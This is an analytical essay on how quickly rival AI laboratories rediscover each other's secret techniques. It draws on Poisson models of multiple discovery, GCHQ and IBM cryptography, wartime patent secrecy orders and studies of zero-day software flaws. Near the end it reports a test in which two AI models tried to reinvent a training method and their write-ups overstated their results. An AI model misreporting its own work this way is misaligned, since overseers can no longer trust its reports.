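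Two and a half years later, capabilities have not diverged as Aschenbrenner predicted. The best open-weight models are still only about three to ten months behind. He also wrote that the lead would disappear if laboratories leaked their secrets, and described security so poor that staff gossiped at parties and passers-by could look through office windows. Leaks may explain the small gap, and so may distillation. But if a large gap would be taken as proof that secrets are valuable, and a small one would be attributed to leaks, then the size of the gap is weak evidence for or against their value.

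Aschenbrenner also gave an example of secrets that seem to last. Several people said that they could tell a competitor enough in an hour to wipe out their trading firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets and stay ahead. If this is right, rich and motivated competitors have failed to rediscover ideas that take only an hour to explain. However, the example includes only firms that survived. Nobody would cite a firm whose competitors had worked out its strategy and competed away its profits, so the example has its own selection bias, in the opposite direction.

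Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar claim in a public interview in March 2025, when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not explain the figure or say how long such a secret lasts. A secret could be worth that much without lasting long, since the strong technique in the earlier invented example saved $100 million in two and a half months. Amodei also did not suggest that such innovations were beyond capable rivals, and he described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

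Dean (2025) took the idea of short but valuable secrets further in *Security Forecast*, which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of how the race to build advanced AI might go. Dean measured a company's security by whether a thief could obtain a tenth of the most important ten kilobytes of information from the past month. Ten kilobytes of plain text is about four pages, while a model's weights take up something like two terabytes. Dean thought about 1,000 employees had broad access to a leading company's insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

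Dean's definition includes the assumption that the latest few pages are worth stealing, so it is not independent evidence that they are. The forecast does not depend on secrets that last for years. In it, Chinese developers are about six months behind the best American internal models until they steal a model's weights in early 2027. Dean and Amodei could both be right about the value of secrets even if rivals usually rediscover them within a year.

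AI laboratories have a commercial interest in making such claims. Investors will pay more for a company with knowledge its competitors lack, and a government that regards the company's secrets as a national asset may help to guard them. Amodei made the remark about $100 million secrets while asking for more help from the US government against industrial espionage. Aschenbrenner, who was not speaking for a laboratory, was also campaigning for much tighter security with government support. This does not make their claims false, and both had seen things that outsiders had not. But without examples or a method behind the figures, the claims are weak evidence of what a typical secret is worth.

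A commenter on the post by Buck and Anders, who had no evident commercial motive, had the impression that laboratories had kept many trade secrets from public research. The commenter believed that much more knowledge flowed between laboratories than from laboratories to open-source developers, and was puzzled that open models were still so close behind. The commenter suggested that distillation might matter more than Buck and Anders had implied, that the open models might not really be that good, or that perhaps the trade secrets "don't matter that much".

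If the commenter's last suggestion is right, the record is missing many secrets, but a laboratory gains little from keeping them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide some evidence for this. They estimate that differences in training computation explain 80–90% of the differences in performance among frontier models, which leaves only a modest role for techniques that one leading developer has and the others lack. The estimate does not rule out valuable secrets that all the leading developers have found, because those would not make one frontier model better than another.

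## The view that the missing cases could move the estimate either way

Silent multiples, the secrets that several laboratories hold independently, are the main reason to doubt that the missing cases all point to long leads. Outsiders cannot distinguish a technique that no rival has found from one that several rivals have found and kept secret. A third position in the debate is therefore that the visible record is not enough to determine the size or direction of the error.

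### Silent multiples

In the example of 100 secrets, rivals rediscovered 48 within two years, but only 34 of those became visible. The other 14 were silent multiples. On the same assumptions, the first rival found them after about ten months on average. They look like complete successes for secrecy because outsiders still don't know about them after 24 months. Anyone who assumed that the lead lasted as long as the secret would overestimate the lead more than twofold.

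In that example, where rivals publish half of what they find, silent multiples make up about one in five of the 66 hidden techniques. If rivals publish only 5%, they make up 43 of 95, or nearly half. The industry's move towards secrecy has made it easier to keep a technique out of the record, so a technique's absence is now weaker evidence that nobody else has found it.

Even the lab that holds an unpublished technique may not know whether other labs have found it too. The Chinchilla scaling laws were a silent multiple, found by more than one lab but not published, until DeepMind published them. OpenAI reportedly believed, mistakenly, that other labs had also found its reasoning method.

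Something similar can happen without deliberate secrecy. Under the max-flow min-cut theorem, the most that can flow through a network equals the capacity of its tightest bottleneck. Its documented discoverers are Ford and Fulkerson in 1954 and Anton Kotzig in 1956. But Claude Shannon and colleagues wrote in a 1956 paper, quoted by Whitty, that communication theorists had apparently accepted the result without proof for some time. A historian who counted publications would miss most of the people who already relied on it.

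### Forestalled multiples

Merton was more interested in forestalled multiples, the apparent singletons that would have had a second finder if publication had not ended the search.

Much of the evidence for them comes from how scientists behave. Merton argued that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority if nobody else were likely to make their discoveries, which the historian of science John Hedley Brooke counts among Merton's more plausible arguments. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) called multiples an occupational hazard that scientists know about and often act on. When Otto Hahn discovered mesothorium, a rival, Bertram Boltwood, remarked, "I was almost there myself". Norbert Wiener sent off a short note on potential theory a day after a competitor, Bouligand, had submitted his results to the French Academy in a sealed envelope.

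This evidence shows that forestalling happens, but not how often. Scientists may race against rivals who do not exist, and people remember near misses better than the many projects on which nobody else was working. In a 1966 survey by Hagstrom, which Clancy reviews, 63% of 1,947 academics said that someone had anticipated their work at least once. This supports Merton less strongly than it first appears to, because Clancy estimates from another answer in the survey that the risk on any single project was only about 2.5%. Over a career of forty such projects, a scientist would still have a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once.

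A change in American patent rules gives a more direct measure of forestalling. When the patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%, according to work by Lück and colleagues that Clancy describes. Some inventors evidently dropped or changed their plans once they could see what others had done. Infringement is an imperfect sign of independent invention, but the effect looks real and fairly modest.

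A secret technique cannot forestall rivals, so they keep looking for it and may find it. Rates of multiple discovery in open science, such as Clancy's tentative 2–3%, could therefore be too low for secret techniques, even in fields where just as many researchers are trying just as hard.

But secrecy also deprives rivals of ideas that might have led them to the technique. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists largely stopped meeting colleagues from the other side. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that they grew less alike with each year of the war. Clancy takes this as a sign that the two communities moved to different problems rather than making the same discoveries in parallel. If AI laboratories diverge in the same way, rivals could be less likely to have found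 a hidden technique than the published record suggests. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger in AI.

### How secrecy hides multiples

A simple model shows how secrecy can make multiples look rarer than they are. Suppose that all ideas are equally easy, that the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one per idea, and that each discoverer publishes independently with probability p. An idea is visible if at least one discoverer publishes it, and looks like a multiple if at least two do. Then:

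share of visible ideas that look like multiples = 1 − p / (e^p − 1)

If everyone publishes, the share is about 42%. If only 30% publish, it falls to about 14%, even though the ideas and their discoverers are the same.

Out of 1,000 such ideas, 632 have at least one discoverer, and 264 of those (42%) have two or more. When 30% of discoverers publish, outsiders see 259 ideas. Of these, 149 (57%) had two or more discoverers, so the selection argument is right that visible ideas have more discoverers than average. But only 37 of the 259 (14%) look like multiples to outsiders, because most of the other discoverers did not publish.

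In the earlier model, by contrast, the visible rediscovery rate was 100% no matter how little rivals published. The results differ mainly because the earlier model starts with a laboratory known to hold a secret, so a single rival's publication proves rediscovery. In the present model, nobody knows about the silent discoverers, so it takes two publications to reveal a multiple. An investigator with access to a laboratory's files could count in the first way, and the resulting visible rate of 100% can only be too high. A historian who has only the published papers must count in the second way and may well get a rate that is too low.

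Variation in difficulty also changes the result. If half the ideas have two discoverers on average and half have 0.1, the overall average is still about one, but the share that look like multiples is 62% when everyone publishes and 25% when 30% do. Both figures are higher than before because the easy ideas have most of the discoverers.

Even without this complication, the published record is not enough to determine the true share. When all ideas are equally easy to discover, the record depends only on the average number of discoverers multiplied by the probability that each one publishes. The three cases below would produce the same record.

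| Average discoverers per idea | Share of discoverers who publish | Visible ideas that look like multiples | Discovered ideas that really are multiples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 42% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% | 84% |

To choose between these cases, an observer would need to know how much laboratories withhold, which is the very thing they do not disclose.

### The Poisson debate

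Sociologists and psychologists of science faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they tried to work out how many possible discoveries nobody had made. Simonton summarises one side of the dispute in *Select Publication Abstracts*. His 1978 study fitted a Poisson distribution to the classic lists of multiple discoveries and treated discovery as largely a matter of chance.

In 1983 Brannigan and Wanner proposed a different distribution, the contagious Poisson, in which each discovery changes the probability that the same thing will be discovered again. According to Simonton, they argued that the contagion should be negative, because scientists communicate and news of one discovery makes a second less likely, as in Merton's account of forestalling.

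Simonton replied in 1986 that the contagion in three collections of multiples was very small, and positive rather than negative. The two distributions therefore gave almost the same predictions. Both implied that more than a third of possible discoveries were "nulltons", which nobody made, and that nulltons outnumbered multiples. The reply is evidence against the idea that forestalling is very common, but does not rule it out. Differences in how easy discoveries are would also be expected to produce a positive value, and could hide some forestalling.

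Another of Simonton's 1986 papers matters more for the question of secrecy. In it, he built six simulations on the same random mechanism, adding features such as communication between researchers and variation in the chance of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples by number of finders, but they gave different numbers of nulltons. A model can therefore fit the visible cases well and still be badly wrong about the missing ones.

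The example of 100 secrets shows how large the disagreement can be. On average, about 20.8 of the secrets (f₁) have exactly one rival who publishes them and 9.3 (f₂) have exactly two. If the same Poisson distribution applies to every secret, the number with no rival who publishes them is f₁²/(2f₂), or about 23. Under a geometric distribution, which has a longer tail, it is f₁²/f₂, or about 47. The true number is 66. Both formulas leave out most of the hard secrets, because hard secrets contribute almost nothing to f₁ or f₂.

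The Poisson figure is still useful as a minimum. If the number of publishers for each secret follows a Poisson distribution and the secrets differ only in difficulty, the expected number of hidden secrets is at least f₁²/(2f₂). No formula of this kind gives a maximum, because a laboratory could hold a thousand more secrets so difficult that none would be likely to be published.

The choice of distribution remains open. Li and colleagues found a long tail in Merton's list, one of the lists that Simonton had thought close to Poisson. Both descriptions may be nearly right for the many discoveries with two or three finders, but the distributions differ most for discoveries with very many finders or none. Discoveries with no finders are the ones that matter for secrecy, and no list of multiples includes them.

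### Bounds on the true rate

Without a distribution, an observer can still put bounds on the true rate. Suppose the observer knows that laboratories hold 100 secrets and that rivals have published 34 of them. The rediscovery rate is then between 34%, if rivals found none of the other 66, and 100%, if they found them all. The true figure in the example is 48%, but the observer cannot determine that from the publications. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unseen secrets. For instance, if rivals found at most half of the 66, the rate is between 34% and 67%.

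Outsiders can conclude less because they do not know the number of secrets in AI. With U unseen secrets, the lower bound on the rediscovery rate is 34/(34 + U). It falls to about 10% if U is 300 and about 1% if U is 3,400, while the upper bound stays at 100%. A list of 34 rediscovered techniques is therefore compatible, on its own, with almost any rate.

This problem affects the study of discovery in general. Merton pointed out that historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually not how many others were working on it without success. So nobody could say how many capable people had to be working on a problem before a discovery became likely.

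### Counting techniques and weighing them

Even a perfect count would not show how much secrecy was worth, because some techniques improve efficiency far more than others. Dario Amodei has said that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get more from its computing power. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes him as saying that many of these multiply compute efficiency by about 1.2, some by about 2, and occasionally one by about 10.

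Many small gains can produce a large one if they multiply. Ten gains of a factor of 1.2 each give a combined factor of about 6.2, and thirteen give slightly more than 10. In practice the gains may overlap, since two techniques that remove the same waste cannot both save the full amount.

Suppose a laboratory has twelve secret techniques whose gains multiply. Ten of them each reduce the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 1.2, one reduces it by a factor of 2, and one by a factor of 10. A rival that finds only the ten small ones has rediscovered 83% of the secrets but still needs twenty times as much computation as the laboratory to match its performance. A rival that finds only the two large ones is much closer behind, needing 6.2 times as much, even though it has rediscovered only 17% of the secrets.

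The size of the gain also determines how long a technique must stay secret to repay the cost of secrecy. For the laboratory in the first invented example, which spends $40 million a month on training, a gain of 1.2 is worth $8 million a month and a gain of 10 is worth $360 million. If secrecy costs $100 million, the laboratory needs a lead of twelve and a half months to recover that cost from the smaller gain, but only a little over a week from the larger one.

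A rediscovery rate can also mislead if it counts a technique as rediscovered once *any* rival has found it. Merton argued that if a great scientist's discoveries had stayed unknown, others would have made them again, but that it would have taken many scientists to do so. The same could be true of a leading laboratory. Suppose five rivals each rediscover a different two of its ten small techniques. The rediscovery rate is 100%, yet each rival still lacks eight of the ten and remains at a 4.3-fold disadvantage on these techniques, though it may make up the difference with secrets of its own. The overall rate is therefore almost no help in judging any one competitor's position.

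### Whether large ideas stay hidden longer

If rivals found large and small ideas equally quickly, the count would at least be a fair guide to how long valuable secrets last. But there are reasons to think rivals find large ideas faster than small ones, and also reasons to think they find them more slowly.

Important ideas attract more people. Clancy reports that Hill and Stein, who study structural biology, used information available before a project began to predict how often other scientists would cite work on a given protein. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. Proteins that two or more teams solved independently also received more citations over five years, 26 on average compared with 17 for the rest. In Clancy's illustration of what this could mean for rediscovery, if the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2–3% a year, probably nobody will make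 it within twenty years. If an important idea has a 10% chance each year, the chance that nobody finds it in that time is only 12%.

This reasoning applies to ideas whose importance is clear in advance. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect, since few people look for them. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, may be an example from AI. Josephson notes that when it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models and saw little benefit, but it became valuable as models grew. If a company had kept it secret, rivals would at first have had little reason to look for it.

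Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, also gives a reason why few developers may be able to find the largest ideas. His team divided advances into those that help at any scale and those that show their benefit only with a lot of computation. A developer without enough computing power might try an idea of the second kind, see no improvement and abandon it. On a small model with 165 million parameters, three advances of the first kind together gave a gain of about 3.5. The transformer, an advance of the second kind, gives a gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that advances of the second kind account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

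The 99% figure is weak evidence about secrets because nearly all the large advances in Josephson's survey are the transformer and its derivatives, and because the survey covered well-documented models and so omits the same cases as the rest of the record. The researcher Tom Davidson also objected that laboratories can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, which many other researchers cannot afford. But the group of researchers who could find such techniques is not tiny. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on weaker chips than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and with about 9% of the chip-hours, yet according to Josephson its most important innovations were of the kind that works best at scale.

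A laboratory will probably also guard a tenfold gain more carefully than a 1.2-fold gain, which makes leaks and voluntary disclosure less likely but doesn't affect the chance of rediscovery. A large idea could therefore be rediscovered early and still stay hidden for a long time. Suppose only five rivals have the computing power to find it, each has a 30% chance of doing so within two years, and a rival who finds it publishes only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one rival finds it is 83%, but the chance that outsiders hear of it is only 7%.

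## How often secrets were rediscovered in fields where the hidden cases can be counted

We could determine how often rivals rediscover secrets from a list that included each secret whether or not anyone else had found it, but not from publications. Such a list is possible when secrets come out for a reason unrelated to rediscovery, such as the end of a war or the theft of a whole archive.

Suppose that rivals have rediscovered a share r of all secrets. A rediscovered secret comes to light with probability d₁, and a secret that nobody has rediscovered comes to light with probability d₀. Then:

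share of disclosed secrets that rivals had rediscovered = r × d₁ / (r × d₁ + (1 − r) × d₀)

If d₁ and d₀ are equal, this share is r, the true rate. In the earlier example of 100 secrets, r was 48%. If d₁ were 80% and d₀ 20%, the rate among disclosed secrets would be 79%. If d₀ were zero, it would be 100% whatever the true rate was.

Even with a fair list of secrets, the investigator must still find out which ones rivals had discovered, and rivals who kept quiet are easy to miss.

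### Secrets disclosed after others had found them

Two famous cases from cryptography fail the test. One is public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Each person publishes one key that anybody can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key secret for decrypting it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced the idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA, a practical system based on it.

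Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography before academic researchers did. James Ellis wrote an internal report on the idea in 1970, Clifford Cocks followed in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson wrote reports in 1974 and 1976, according to a textbook from O'Reilly. The mathematics blog The Aperiodical notes that Cocks's method was essentially RSA, four years before RSA was invented publicly. GCHQ officially disclosed the work only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted that GCHQ and his own group had invented the same thing in parallel.

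The other case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference carries through the cipher. In July 1990, Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* applied it to weakened versions of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed around 1974 and the US government had adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. The attack broke an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key for any version with up to 15 rounds.

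The full cipher held up well against the attack. Its substitution tables resisted it much better than random tables would have, which suggested that IBM had already known about the technique. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this shortly before Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* went to press. Coppersmith's 1994 paper *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* described the safeguards, which meant that an attacker would need more than a million gigabytes of encrypted text of their own choosing. An encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL cites the journalist Steven Levy for the claim that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked IBM to keep the technique secret. Coppersmith said it was kept secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it could have harmed national security.

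| Technique | Secret discovery | Open discovery | Lag (years) | Holder's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 | 1997 |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 | 1997 |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 or later | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 or less | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 | 1994 |

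In every row, the holder disclosed its secret only after someone else had published it, when there was little left to protect. The table therefore gives a rediscovery rate of 100%, and would do so even if GCHQ and IBM had a hundred other secrets that nobody has rediscovered.

The lags are more useful than the rate because they show how long each holder was ahead of open researchers. They also set a maximum on its lead over everyone, which may have been shorter because another intelligence agency could have made the same discovery and kept it secret. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, pointed out that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had developed public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British.

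GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead of up to six years in public-key cryptography, which later became the basis of internet security. Schneier thinks GCHQ did not see that its invention could solve the problem of distributing keys, and that digital signatures never occurred to its staff. Those uses were obvious to people trying to secure business and personal communications, but not to people working for the military. An AI laboratory is less likely to waste a technique, because it sells the kind of product that the technique improves.

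Cryptography in the 1970s also had far fewer researchers who published their work than AI has now, so a 16-year lag would be a poor forecast of how long it would take others to rediscover a new training method.

### Eleven thousand patent applications released together

Disclosure at the end of the Second World War was much closer to fair. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. Examiners sent applications related to national defence to a special division, where reviewers from four agencies read them. Any one reviewer's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses the agencies' archives to study what happened to these inventions.

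Army records show 11,182 secrecy orders up to mid-June 1945, and about one in 25 wartime patent applications received one. The share was far higher in some fields. Among applications that eventually became patents, the orders covered 71% in cryptography and 61% in radar in those fields' peak years. On 30 November 1945, the patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mostly for nuclear inventions.

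The release largely passes the test because it depended on the war, not on whether anyone had rediscovered the inventions. There were two exceptions. First, officials could lift an order early if they decided that the enemy had comparable technology, and this kind of disclosure biases a sample. Gross found that such individual decisions were relatively rare. Of the 6,353 secret patents in the data, 18% were granted before the general release, and officials had apparently lifted the orders on most of these during 1945. Second, the nuclear patents from the Manhattan Project stayed secret for much longer, and Gross leaves them out, so the sample lacks some of the most closely guarded secrets of the war.

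Gross does not count how many of the inventions someone else also made independently. The patent office's files might allow such a count. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the office held an interference proceeding to decide who had priority, and Gross understands that examiners could still compare new applications with secret ones. The proceedings had to wait until the office lifted the secrecy order. A second inventor who applied for a patent on the same radar component would probably have received a secrecy order too, so the programme could have created silent multiples that published sources would miss.

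Gross did measure how secrecy affected later inventions that built on the secret ones. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same class and year, so comparing secret and ordinary patents directly would mislead. Nearly all the secrecy orders ended together, which meant that an application from 1940 could be secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross used this difference in duration by comparing each year's secret patents with ordinary patents of the same class and year, then looking at how the gap between them changed from 1940 to 1945.

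Among inventors and firms without contracts from the main wartime research office, patents kept secret for longer were less likely ever to be cited. Relative to patents that were not secret, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 4 to 22 points. Contractors showed no such effect, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the difference later faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause people to forget the ideas permanently.

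The orders also seem to have kept the ideas out of circulation. Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Until 1945, the stems from secret patents spread no faster than the rest through other patents or books, but then their use jumped. If many outsiders had been independently publishing the same inventions, their vocabulary would probably have spread earlier. This is only weak evidence that rediscovery was rare, since an independent inventor might have chosen different words or been under a secrecy order too.

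Gross's results are good evidence that secrecy deprives rivals of ideas to build on, but they don't show how often rivals rediscover a secret because they keep searching for it. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Most of the wartime inventors had meant to disclose their work, since they had applied for patents, whereas an AI laboratory chooses what to hide and may choose the ideas it thinks are hardest to find. Fewer people than usual were also searching during the war. Patent applications fell by nearly half between the start of the war and 1943 as resources moved into military production, while the number of people looking for better AI techniques has been growing. Even an exact count of wartime rediscoveries would probably be too low for AI.

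### A private stock of software flaws

Researchers have measured rediscovery rates in software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program, and a zero-day vulnerability is one for which the program's maker has not yet released a fix. Governments and private companies stockpile zero-day vulnerabilities to break into computers. Their decision to keep a flaw secret or report it depends partly on how soon someone else will find it, much like an AI laboratory's decision about whether to publish a technique.

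RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart obtained rare access to one such stock for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They analysed more than 200 zero-day flaws, and the code for exploiting them, which a private group of researchers had collected between 2002 and 2016. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. A flaw was in the sample because the group had found it, whether or not anyone else had, so it passes the test better than any of the other samples.

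Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock of secret software flaws within a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that 40% of the flaws became public over the life of the collection, but that the risk in the first 90 days was below 1%.

An annual rate understates the losses over several years, because they build up. If a constant share a of the remaining secrets is lost each year, the share lost after five years is 1 − (1 − a)⁵. The table applies this formula to the RAND rate and to two round figures in the range other researchers have found for widely used software.

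| Found by others each year | Found within five years | Average wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 17 |
| 15% | 56% | 6 |
| 20% | 67% | 4.5 |

The 17-year wait in the first row does not fit RAND's finding that exploits last 6.9 years on average after their initial discovery. At a constant rate, that average would mean losing about 13.5% a year and just over half in five years. The most likely explanation is that the rate is not constant. About a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The easy flaws drop out soon after the group finds them, and the hard ones stay in the stock for years and lower the annual rate. The 6.9-year average is therefore a better guide to how long a laboratory's new secret will last, while the 5.7% annual rate is a better guide to how much of an existing collection will be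 lost next year.

Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that indicated whether its life would be long or short. If the same is true of AI techniques, a laboratory would have trouble telling which secrets deserve the most protection.

The sample is fair, but the method of detecting rediscovery misses some cases. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a set of conference slides, makes clear that the researchers compared the private stock with public information. They would not have detected a foreign intelligence service that found one of the flaws and used it quietly. The 5.7% is therefore the rate of publicly visible rediscovery, and the true rate must be at least as high. In the earlier Poisson model, a visible rate of 5.7% corresponds to a true rate of 11% if half of all finders disclose what they find, and 25% if only one in five does.

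Logan Brown, the chief executive of a company that sells flaws, gave a much shorter estimate. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported Brown as saying that their average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Brown noted that the security industry had grown enormously in recent years, so an average that reaches back to 2002 might be out of date. This is one seller's impression, though, and a flaw can also lose its value when the maker rewrites the program for an unrelated reason.

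### Duplicate reports of the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied rediscovery among publicly known software flaws. People who find flaws often report them to the software's maker, and sometimes a second person reports the same one before the fix comes out. They counted these duplicates among 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rate |
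|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, published that July, had rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers, partly because it counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had generated.

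The overall rate is more than double RAND's, but the two measure different things. RAND's flaws came from a group that wanted to use them, and about 60% affected closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in open-source software that somebody had chosen to report. Their data can't include a flaw that an intelligence agency holds and nobody reports, and they are more likely to include a flaw that many people found than one that few people found. The sample therefore fails the test that disclosure be independent of rediscovery, and its rate should be too high as an estimate for secret flaws.

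Other errors make the rate too low. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once the maker has released a fix, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. A person connected with OpenSSL said this could be as little as seven days. Records also omit some rediscoveries. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

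Herr and colleagues report the share of flaws that others rediscover within a year, but it would be rash to compound these shares over five years as if they were steady annual rates. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate within one month of the first report, and 10.2% within twelve. At the first month's pace, 58% would have had one after a year. Rediscovery probably slowed both because fixes ended the count and because the remaining flaws were harder to find. The five-year rates of 56% and 67% are therefore rough illustrations of how losses build up, not measurements.

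The data show that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If all Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find and had stayed open to duplicate reports for equally long, a Poisson distribution would predict that about 6% of those with any duplicates had two or more. The actual share was about 20%. For Android, the predicted share is 12% and the actual share about 30%. One flaw had eleven duplicate reports. Lists of scientific multiples have the same long tail, but these data also include discoveries with only one known finder.

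Severe flaws may be harder to rediscover than minor ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of flaws in its most severe category had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories. If valuable AI techniques follow the same pattern, a simple count of rediscoveries would overstate how quickly secrecy loses its value. However, a severe flaw may take more skill but no more money to find, whereas a large AI technique may be impossible to find without enough computing power.

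A leak provides one more very small sample. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and only one of the five serious flaws in them had already been found in use elsewhere and fixed. Whether a flaw leaked probably did not depend on whether someone else had found it, because thieves take what they can reach. The resulting rate of 20% is close to the highest of the public figures, but with five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 72%. Herr and colleagues warn that nobody outside the NSA knows what share of its collection these flaws made up. The 20% is also not an annual rate, because the flaws were of different and mostly unknown ages.

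Of all these fields, the search for software flaws is probably the most like AI research, because many well-paid people are looking for the same kind of thing at the same time. Any given flaw should be easier to rediscover than a training technique, because everybody can examine the same finished program and a crash on an ordinary computer is often enough to show that something is wrong, while testing a new training method may take an expensive experiment. But a large program has many flaws and an attacker needs only one that works, so two attackers can both succeed without finding the same one. AI laboratories often face the same bottleneck and may have fewer ways around it, which would make them more likely to find the same technique.

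The software rates therefore cannot be applied directly to AI, but they are still a useful check on intuition. Even with thousands of people searching, most of the recorded flaws had no known second finder within a year. Unless nearly all of the other finders kept quiet, competition alone does not guarantee that rivals will find almost everything within months. The figures also do not support the belief that a typical secret is safe for decades, since 40% of one private group's carefully guarded collection became public in 14 years.

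### Asking AI models to rediscover a method

Researchers can also avoid the problem of missing cases by setting up the search themselves. They choose a technique, give the problem it solves to searchers who have not seen it, and record what they find. The researchers see the failures as well as the successes, so they can count both.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) described a test of this kind, in which AI models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had developed. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

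These percentages show how much of one technique's benefit a model recovered. They are not rediscovery rates, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% does not mean it would find 15% of a laboratory's secrets. The share of the benefit recovered is closer to what the value of secrecy depends on. If a rival recovered only 15% of the gain, the holder would keep most of its advantage, even if the rival's method looked similar on paper.

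The test measures how well AI models search, but a rival laboratory has many experienced researchers, far more computing power, months to spend and the option of dropping one approach for another. Its researchers also hear what other people in the field are trying. Even if a single attempt has only a 5% chance of finding a technique, the chance that at least one of forty independent attempts succeeds is 87%. The industry as a whole could therefore still rediscover techniques quickly, even though two models failed on one problem. The human method may also have been unusually hard to find, and in any case its inventors had made it public.

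AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the output. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. The case studies support the same conclusion as Epoch AI's test, but they are weaker evidence about rediscovery because they test whether an agent can do acceptable research on the same question, not whether it finds the same answer.

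Two newer models in Epoch AI's test did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are not rediscoveries. They still did not fully solve the task. This fits the idea that practical know-how can remain valuable after the main idea is public, although the models may have used the information poorly.

New models soon learn about any published method, so a test of this kind needs a steady supply of techniques that they cannot have read about, which AI laboratories have. A laboratory could run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that nothing would leak, and measure how often the model found the laboratory's unpublished techniques. This would cover both failed and successful secrets, and the laboratory could repeat the test as models improve and do more of its rivals' research.

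## What later disclosures and leaks show about AI laboratories' techniques

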